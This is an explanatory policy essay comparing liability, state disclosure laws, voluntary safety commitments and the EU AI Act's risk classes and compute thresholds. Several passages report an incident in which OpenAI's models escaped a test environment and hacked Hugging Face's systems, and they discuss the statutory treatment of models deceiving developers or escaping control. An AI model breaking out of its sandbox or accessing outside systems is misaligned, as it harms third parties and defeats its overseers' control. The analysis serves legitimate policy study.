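The pledge itself never becomes binding. In a negligence case, the court considers what careful companies do, so a developer can lose even if it signed nothing. A signatory that breaks the pledge is not liable for negligence until somebody gets hurt.

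Wildeford takes this argument from *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think existing law could already hold developers liable in three situations. A company might carelessly develop a system that creates a destructive computer worm, a system might pursue its goals in a harmful way, or a company might fail to put in place reasonable safeguards against criminal use. The third is probably the hardest to prove, since the developer will say that the criminal caused the harm.

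Companies could agree to do very little and then cite each other's low standards in court as a defense. An American appeals court rejected this kind of defense in the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932. Two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm, and neither had a working radio to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand explained that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a precaution, and that courts have the final say on what care requires.

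In a later case, Hand put the test as a formula. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

*cost of precaution < probability of harm × size of harm*

In the earlier testing example, a developer could spend $20 million on tests to prevent $100 million of expected harm. Skipping the tests is negligent under Hand's formula, even if every other developer skips them.

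Companies seem to take the legal risk seriously. Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots. OpenAI faces a class action over its models' break-in at Hugging Face. The plaintiffs argue that the models' autonomy does not excuse the company, and they rely on a California law against computer hacking. The case may therefore show whether a developer is liable for what its agents do, but it does not yet test how pledges turn into a standard of care.

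The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises AI companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that such commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general, and what state law requires of them. This advice suggests that pledges can have legal consequences. But that risk also weakens voluntary commitments, because if a promise can later become evidence against a company, its lawyers will want it to promise less, and in vaguer language.

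Wildeford thinks voluntary commitments also work because companies know that a public breach may bring new laws. The threat of new laws grew in November 2026, when Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. WilmerHale expects them to question developers about how they test and monitor their models. But this argument is awkward for anyone who opposes all regulation, since it makes voluntary commitments depend on the prospect of binding law.

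### When the first accident is too large

The best objection to relying on companies and courts is that both learn from accidents. Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law only after the Austin Dam collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people. Wildeford contrasts the dam with a powerful AI system, which might do global harm before anyone could correct the mistake. Aviation also had decades to turn its voluntary practices into rules, while AI models change greatly within a year or two. Wildeford supports voluntary commitments but concludes that binding rules will probably have to replace them.

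Liability also did not prevent the incidents of summer 2026. Negligence and computer-crime law applied to OpenAI throughout, yet Basu cites a *New York Times* report that its executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. This case shows that the fear of lawsuits was not enough to make a leading developer careful about a risk its own staff had pointed out. One case can't show how often that fear does make companies careful, since accidents that never happen don't make the news.

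The case for liability also depends on whether a company could pay. In the testing example, the developer's $10 billion in assets would not cover a $100 billion disaster, so it was better off skipping the tests. Supporters of liability can reply that the leading companies are now much bigger. Basu mentions that OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Its shares would presumably fall after a disaster, but a company of that size might still be able to pay $100 billion. If it were certain to pay, spending $20 million on the tests would reduce its expected damages by $100 million.

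Victims do not always win, though. Liability makes the tests worthwhile for the company only if

*chance that victims win × expected harm prevented > cost of the tests*

With these figures, the chance has to be above one in five. Victims of a break-in that leaves computer records may well have such a chance. The families of people killed by an engineered virus might not, because they would have to trace the virus to one company's model and prove that better safeguards would have stopped whoever made the virus. And no company could pay for a pandemic that did tens of trillions of dollars in damage.

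Defenders of self-regulation answer that regulators have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from either, so a rule written now rests on guesswork. They can add that small accidents usually come before large ones, and that companies and courts have already begun to respond to them. OpenAI was facing a class action within about three months of confirming that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and by then six developers had promised controls against such intrusions. This reply is fairly convincing for hacking by AI agents, where near misses are common and victims tend to notice them, but much less so for biological weapons, where the first clear sign of a failed safeguard might be an outbreak.

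### What the state disclosure laws require

Supporters of the second position share many of these doubts about detailed safety rules, but they do not want to take companies at their word. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the conservative think tank American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

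California passed the first such state law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on condition that the legislature amend it to bring it closer to California's law. The terms below are those Hochul and the legislature agreed on. Illinois has since enacted its own law. AEI describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

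| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took over 10²⁶ computing operations to train | The same |
| What the safety framework must contain | The company's "approach" to catastrophic risk | How the company handles the risk, "in detail" |
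| Normal deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who enforces the law in court | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |

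In New York, a large developer must write a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased models from theft, uses outside evaluators, controls its internal use of the models and responds to incidents. It must publish the framework, put it into practice and review it at least once a year. If it makes an important change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

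When the developer releases a model, it must also publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, with a summary of its risk assessments and outside evaluators' work. If something then goes seriously wrong, the developer has 72 hours to tell the state, or 24 if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California also shortens its deadline in an emergency.

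These duties concern catastrophic risks, which both states define as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise in certain ways, such as through expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's control.

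The list of reportable incidents is correspondingly narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer can count without any injury, but only if the deception makes a catastrophe more likely, and behaviour during evaluations is excepted. If a model got out of a test environment and broke into another company's computers, as OpenAI's models did, but injured nobody and did much less than $1 billion in damage, the developer might not have to report it. The laws could therefore leave out some of the near misses that regulators would most like to learn from.

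### Making a company answer for its own promises

The main argument for these laws is that they make a company's own promises legally binding. In California, a large developer that fails to follow its published framework breaks the law, and the attorney general can ask a court to fine it. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework.

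Suppose a company promises to have outsiders test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons, then skips the test before a profitable release. The company may be embarrassed if it made the promise only under the White House accord, but it can also be liable for up to $1 million if it wrote the promise into its California framework. The attorney general does not have to know which test is best, because the court decides whether the company kept its promise.

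The state still has to find out about dangers inside companies. California protects employees who work on critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger, which gives the state a source of information inside the company. Large developers there must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models, which partly covers models that the public never sees.

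Disclosure can help victims in court too. They can't sue under New York's law itself, but they can still bring an ordinary negligence claim. A developer's published framework is a written record of what it considered careful, and other companies' frameworks help show what is normal in the industry. People who favour liability therefore have some reason to support disclosure, even if they dislike most regulation.

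Wildeford's example of environmental review is a warning for mandatory disclosure, because the law behind it mainly requires agencies to study and publish the effects of their decisions and does not forbid harmful ones. A duty to publish can become a heavy burden if opponents can challenge every document in court. New York has limited this danger by leaving enforcement to the attorney general, but the law may then go unenforced if the attorney general lacks the staff or the interest.

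### The company still writes the standard

Critics object that a disclosure law lets each company choose the safety standard it will be held to. A developer that promises an outside test before every release breaks that promise if it misses one, but it could hardly break a promise to "consider outside testing where appropriate". The law may therefore penalise more careful companies, and lawyers who already advise caution about voluntary commitments will probably recommend the vaguer wording. Differences between companies' safeguards, such as those between Meta's and OpenAI's, would remain legal.

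The penalties are also small. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would lose 0.2% of it to a $1 million fine. If the company has a one-in-four chance of being caught, the fine deters only breaches worth less than $250,000 to it. Several violations would cost more, and bad publicity might cost more still. But a developer that expects to earn many millions from an early release will not delay it because of the fine alone.

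Supporters reply that the state still decides which topics a developer must address, including theft, internal use and outside evaluation, even though the developer decides what to say about them. New York also requires detail, which makes it harder to give empty answers. If a developer lowers its standards, it must do so in public and give reasons. Customers, insurers and journalists can then compare it with its rivals. After some years, legislators should also be able to learn from the frameworks and incident reports which safeguards are practical enough to make compulsory. However, New York's new office won't publish its first annual report until 2028, and developers are likely to have replaced today's models several times by then.

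A legislature could answer the objection more directly by adding a minimum standard to the duty to disclose. New York's legislature did so in the bill it passed in June 2025, which would have prohibited the release of a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied against the bill, and Hochul at first proposed replacing nearly all of it with California's text. In the final compromise, legislators kept the 72-hour deadline and the new office but gave up the prohibition and the larger fines. OpenAI and Anthropic then supported the law. People who trust courts to recognise an unreasonable risk will see the compromise as a serious loss, while those who think nobody can yet measure such a risk will see it as a sensible delay.

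## Whether developers keep voluntary safety commitments

The case for lighter measures than binding rules assumes that companies mostly do what they promise. The White House accord of September 2026 offers no evidence on this yet, because its first deadlines fall on 31 December. But AI developers made two earlier sets of safety promises to governments, in Washington in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, and outsiders have checked whether they kept them.

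### The White House promises of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, report publicly on what their models could do, and protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards.

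Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and answered them for each of the 16 companies. A company got a point only if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question asked. Two researchers scored all the items separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

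| Company | Joined | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | 67% each |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% each |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% |
| Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% each |
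| Apple | July 2024 | 13% |

The average score was 53%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%. Wang and colleagues report an average of 44.6% for the eight that joined in September, but the scores they list average 42.9%. Both figures are about 25 points below the July group's average.

The gap between early and later signatories probably owes more to the kind of company that signed than to when it signed, so it is weak evidence that the early signatories were more sincere. Inflection signed in July with the early group but did no better than Adobe or Palantir, which signed later. The other six early signatories were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on carrying out such commitments. Some of the later signatories hardly develop models at all, so a promise to protect model weights is a poor fit for them.

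Scores also varied widely between commitments. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that make neither got the points automatically. The eight that make either averaged 84%. The average across all companies was 34% for inviting outsiders to report flaws and 17% for protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give 22.9% for weights, which can't be right, because with eleven zeros and no score above two thirds, the average can't exceed 21%.) All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which also helps them advertise. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government.

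A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Companies had promised to publish information under just one of the eight commitments, and a firm with good security has reasons not to describe it. So the 17% does not show that companies broke the other 83% of their security promises. Scores can also be too high. Meta earned a point on child protection for working with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A point also does not show that the promise changed anything, since a company might have run the same tests without it.

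The study establishes that, fifteen months after the September signing, the public could confirm only about half of what companies had promised. The scores are now two years old, and the companies may have improved or got worse since.

### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more demanding. Signatories promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025 explaining how they would stay below those thresholds. If they could not stay below them, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

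Many companies missed the deadline or met it only in part. That month the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had failed to fulfil every part of the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, shows that twelve of the twenty companies that had signed by December 2025 had published a framework. Six had none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices.

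Ten months after the deadline, 60% of signatories had kept the promise that was easiest to check. Supporters of voluntary commitments can fairly answer that these twelve included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the American companies whose models most worried people. The deadline also seems to have had some effect, since the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025.

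### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company can fully comply with a safety framework that commits it to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

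All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept in terms that an outsider could check. Nine made no commitment to look for dangers nobody had yet thought of. Most used phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" for serious steps such as pausing development. Low scores are to be expected because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. Stelling and colleagues also scored the companies' documents rather than their conduct, and a company may do more or less than it writes down.

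Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), thinks good practice spreads without a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". The frameworks suggest that good practice has spread slowly. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where banks and airlines have long had risk officers and internal auditors that an AI company could copy.

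### Promises that changed as models improved

Four leading developers have loosened or dropped parts of their safety frameworks since April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's changes, and Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions from xAI and Google DeepMind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, describes the pause commitment in Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy.

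| Company | Earlier promise | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | To release no model with more than "medium" risk | It may release a "high" risk model with safeguards, and would consider releasing a "critical" one if a rival already had |
| xAI, August 2025 | To have outsiders test its safeguards | It may show outsiders unredacted documents, with no promise of testing |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | To treat a substantial speed-up of AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate, as a threshold | The threshold has no number, and the company may take account of how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose |
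| Anthropic, February 2026 | To pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level | No commitment to pause on its own |

Some of these changes may be improvements in other respects. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* credits OpenAI with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together and more attention to misaligned models inside the company. But its author found that the new version was not much of a commitment because it was too vague about how well safeguards must work. Anthropic publicly explained its reasons at length, while Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

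Three of the four companies cited their competitors. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told *TIME* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". As in the testing game from the case for binding rules, each company is willing to be careful only if the others are.

In August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework again. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in the old framework. OpenAI also promised stronger monitoring, so the new version may be stricter in places. But a threshold is meant to settle in advance what a company will do when a model reaches it, and OpenAI reopened that question just as its models were approaching or reaching the thresholds. A count of broken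 promises will make voluntary commitments look more reliable than they are, because it leaves out promises that companies rewrite before they apply.

### Anthropic's risk report and its delayed training run

Anthropic's policy set a threshold at a doubling of the earlier pace of progress, whether observed or expected, if AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In its public risk report of August 2026, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

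*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with a private version that METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the acceleration just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public report therefore gave no false figure, but understated the acceleration by leaving out doubts.

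METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

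Both sides can use this case. Anthropic gave METR internal data and interviews for eleven weeks and let it publish an unflattering conclusion. But the correction came almost three months after the report, and Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could see. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable commercial concern, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's word.

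A company can also fail without knowing it. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in the same August report that its classifiers, the filters that screen for misuse, had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better security for its weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. No law required the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

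Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, was less impressed by the delay. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think this is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because the rest of Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits. Their forecasting model shows a larger effect from another voluntary step Anthropic is experimenting with, a 14-day wait before it uses each new AI model for AI research. If Anthropic kept this up, Lifland expects full automation of that research to arrive about two weeks later.

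Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because a six-week delay may take away much of a company's commercial lead and still give the public very little extra time. The three-day figure depends on a speculative model of future AI progress, but outsiders have no better estimate and can't easily verify the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work.

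The delay is good evidence that a leading company will sometimes hold back without being forced to. But Anthropic had, nine months earlier, dropped its pledge to pause and was free not to delay, so this is poor evidence that companies keep commitments. Amodei does not think voluntary delays are enough, and he proposed legislation in the same essay.

### Signing a code that has a law behind it

Most large developers, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, signed the EU's Code of Practice in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright.

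The long list of signatures on the code of practice is weak evidence that voluntary commitments work, because the AI Act binds providers of general-purpose models whether or not they sign. The code is only one way to show compliance with the Act, so we can infer little from a signature about what a company would do without the Act.

Meta also signed the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments and the 2026 accord, none of which carried a penalty. It refused only the code, which is tied to enforceable duties. That fits the suspicion that companies promise freely when there is no penalty for breaking a promise, although Meta may have disliked the code's contents. Mistral, by contrast, had published no framework under the Seoul commitments by December 2025, yet it signed the code, under which providers of models with systemic risk must give the AI Office one. In May 2026 OpenAI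 (2026) published a separate framework to explain how its practices matched California's law and the code.

GovAI points out that companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. This supports the argument for trying practices voluntarily first, but it gives little reason to keep them voluntary.

### What a fair comparison with binding rules would need

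So far, developers have been best at keeping promises that require little of them or help sell the product. As far as outsiders can tell, they have done worst on demanding promises that nobody can see them keep, and several have rewritten their promises about when to hold back a model. This doesn't prove that a law would do better, since companies break laws too, and Wang and colleagues note that there is little evidence yet on how voluntary and mandatory approaches compare. It would be unfair to compare their 53% with an assumed 100% under regulation.

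A better test would follow one practice, such as protecting weights, in companies that a law covers and companies that it doesn't, before and after the law takes effect. Suppose inspectors found that large developers in California met 40% of a list of security measures before the state's law began and 70% two years later, while developers too small for its main duties went from 30% to 45%. These figures are invented. If both groups would otherwise have improved at the same pace, then:

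*effect of the law = (70 − 40) − (45 − 30) = 15 points*

Half of the large developers' improvement would have happened anyway. In practice, small developers differ from large ones in many ways, so comparing them would give only a rough estimate.

A comparison of voluntary commitments and binding rules would require inspections inside the companies, because a law that compels disclosure will raise any score based on public documents, even if nobody's security improves. The comparison should also count retreats on both sides, including the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules and Anthropic's abandoned pause. It would need to use older evidence on voluntary commitments, because large developers now have binding duties in the EU and California, and their good behavior can't be attributed to voluntary promises alone.

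## How a risk-based law sorts AI and sets duties to match

Duties under the EU's AI Act vary greatly by product. The maker of a spam filter has almost none, while the developer of a frontier model must test it for large-scale dangers and report serious incidents. The risk class of most products depends on their purpose. General-purpose models have no single purpose, so legislators wrote separate rules for them.

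### The classes, their duties and their fines

| Class | Test for entry | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | The practice is on the list in Article 5, such as social scoring | Not to sell or use the system | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| High-risk systems | The AI is part of certain safety-regulated products, or its use is on the list in Annex III, such as recruitment | Risk management, sound training data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy and security; a conformity assessment before sale | €15 million or 3% |
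| Systems with transparency duties | The system talks to people, generates content or recognises emotions | Telling people that they are dealing with AI; marking AI-generated content | €15 million or 3% |
| All other systems | None of the tests above | Supporting the AI literacy of staff | Mostly left to national law |
| General-purpose models | The model can competently perform a wide range of tasks | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data | €15 million or 3% |
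| General-purpose models with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations, or designation by the Commission | The duties in the row above, plus model evaluations, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports and cybersecurity | €15 million or 3% |

*Article 99* sets the fines for AI systems, and *Article 101* sets those for models. For a large company, the maximum fine is a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €100 billion in turnover could owe up to €7 billion (7%) for a banned practice and €3 billion (3%) for most other breaches. Giving the authorities false information about a system can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, according to *EU AI Act penalties enforcement*.

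For small and medium-sized companies, fines involving AI systems are capped at the lower figure. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council extended part of this relief to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the medium-sized category. For a small mid-cap with €100 million in turnover, the maximum fine for breaching a high-risk duty fell from €15 million to €3 million, but the maximum for a banned practice is still €35 million.

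The maximum fines do not rise as steadily as the duties. A company whose chatbot passes itself off as human faces the same 3% ceiling as a developer that skips the safety evaluations of its most capable model. Actual fines should differ more, because under Article 101 the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and what the developer promised in the Code of Practice.

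The list of prohibited practices is short. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes them as manipulative, exploitative, or a means of social control or surveillance. The two newest bans are on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Unusually, they cover both systems meant for that purpose and any general image generator for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and whose provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Two equally capable image generators can therefore fall into different classes because only one company blocks such requests. In effect, the bans create a duty to take precautions, backed by the Act's highest fine.

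The European Commission's online edition of *Article 6* sets out two routes into the high-risk class. One is for products that EU law regulated long before the AI Act, such as lifts and medical devices. The AI must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product must need an outside conformity assessment. The amendments of July 2026 narrowed this route by excluding software used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. In a lift, software that keeps the doors from closing on a passenger would be high-risk, but software that only shortens waiting times normally would not.

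The other route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, policing, migration, and justice and elections. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. But one that profiles people is always high-risk. A provider that claims this exemption must write down its reasons and register the system before selling it, and the authorities can ask to see the reasons.

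### A spam filter, a chatbot, a CV screener and a frontier model

The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* starts with whether the product is an AI system and what purpose its provider has specified. A spam filter that has learned from millions of emails is an AI system, whereas a fixed list of forbidden words probably isn't. Sorting junk mail is neither banned nor on the high-risk list, and the filter doesn't converse with anyone, so its provider only has to support its staff's AI literacy. Since July 2026, the Act has stated that this does not mean guaranteeing any particular level of knowledge.

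The provider of an online shop's customer chatbot has transparency duties. It must design the chatbot so that customers know they are talking to AI, unless that is obvious, and must mark the chatbot's output in a way that software can detect, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains. If the same chatbot were built to decide who gets a bank loan, it would also be high-risk, because Annex III lists assessing people's creditworthiness. The transparency duties would still apply, so a system can be in more than one class.

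Software that screens CVs is on the list too, under employment. A tool that only converts CVs into a common format might be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. A tool that scores applicants on their likely performance can't be exempt, because automatically evaluating personal characteristics is profiling. Its provider will have to check the training data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible, and the employer will have to assign competent people to oversee it. These duties start in December 2027, after a postponement. They won't apply to a tool already on the market by then unless its design changes significantly, but tools meant for public authorities will have to comply by a later deadline.

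A frontier model falls under the Act's other track. If its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities and therefore systemic risk. The Act covers anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A company that uses a general-purpose model only for internal work can sometimes avoid the duties, but the European Commission notes that this exception does not extend to models with systemic risk.

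The developer's own chatbot is a separate product with transparency duties. If another company builds a CV screener on the same model, that company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The model's developer has to give that company the technical information it needs, because the company can't otherwise know much about the limits of a model it didn't train.

### The line at 10²⁵ operations

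An operation here is one addition or multiplication. Developers rarely count them one by one, and the usual estimate is:

*training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Tokens are the pieces of text a model learns from, each a little shorter than an average English word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations for each.

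Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens:

*6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴*

The model is at 60% of the threshold. With twice as many tokens, it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and exceed the threshold. Its developer would then have to notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the estimate. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations. This model is ten times the size of the first, but its training compute is still below the threshold.

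Computing power is a convenient measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts and know which duties to prepare for, whereas safety tests cannot be run until the model exists. The threshold in California, New York and the proposed FRONTIER Act is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. A model with 100 billion parameters crosses the EU threshold when trained on about 17 trillion tokens, and the American one at about 167 trillion.

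### What computing power misses

The computing power used to train a model is at best an indirect measure of danger, because a page about gardening adds as many operations as a page about virology. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Martin Ebers (2024), a professor of IT law, argues that it's a poor measure because risk also depends on a model's design, the quality of its training and the context in which people use it, and because smaller models can match or outperform larger ones. A count of training operations also leaves out the computing power that a model uses after release, when it may work on a single problem for hours.

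Ebers adds that the threshold figure was a political choice, because France and Germany lobbied to keep their start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha below it. That is a reason to distrust the exact figure, but any other would also have been somewhat arbitrary.

A fixed threshold also goes out of date in two opposite ways. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year. A model that needed 10²⁵ operations in 2024 could then be matched in 2026 with 2.5 × 10²⁴, and the newer model would fall outside the presumption despite being just as capable. The Commission would have to lower the threshold to a quarter of its original level to keep covering models with that ability. But developers also buy more computing power each year, so more and more models cross the threshold, including many that are no longer among the most advanced. If the Commission wanted to cover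 only the leading models, it would have to raise the threshold.

The Act's definition of systemic risk refers to the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold as models improve. But a model that can help somebody make a biological weapon doesn't become less dangerous when a better model appears, so lowering the threshold makes more sense for that kind of risk.

Under *Article 51*, the Commission can designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It has to consider criteria such as the model's size, training data, test results and reach. The Act presumes a large reach once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

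The Commission can also change the threshold, or add other indicators, through a delegated act, a secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. In the version of the Act from late July 2026, the threshold was still 10²⁵.

### Revenue, capability and other triggers

California and New York use both computing power and revenue to decide which developers face the heaviest duties, and the FRONTIER Act adds spending on AI. These financial measures are a good guide to whether a company can afford an audit, but they don't reliably show whether its model is dangerous. A well-funded start-up with no revenue could train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and still avoid the heaviest duties in both states.

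A trigger based on capability would track the danger more closely. The companies' own safety frameworks work this way, and so does the AI Act in principle, since computing power only creates a presumption about capabilities. But capabilities are hard to measure reliably. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a study in which small changes in wording made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5–20% of the time. A model could therefore pass or fail a test because of how the examiner phrased the questions.

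In China, a service's capacity to sway public opinion triggers regulatory duties. Levy and Perl observe that this criterion has more to do with political discourse than with harm to individuals.

It seems sensible to use computing power to decide which models to examine closely, and capability tests to decide what their developers must then do. The EU's rules for general-purpose models partly work this way. They depend on the Commission using its power to designate models, because the computing threshold will not catch a small but dangerous model.

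### Whether the classes follow the risk

Ebers supports risk-based regulation but argues that the AI Act isn't a good example of it. The legislators listed the high-risk uses without publishing evidence of how often each one causes harm or explaining how they applied their own criteria. He writes that during the negotiations, the Parliament and the Council added more uses with little or no justification. He regards the result as a largely arbitrary political compromise.

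He argues that the classes are too wide in some places and too narrow in others. A tool that finds duplicate job applications can fall under Annex III, and its provider then has to document why it should be exempt. The Act excludes military AI and leaves self-driving cars mostly to other laws. Health software that is not legally a medical device may not count as high-risk, even if patients rely on it.

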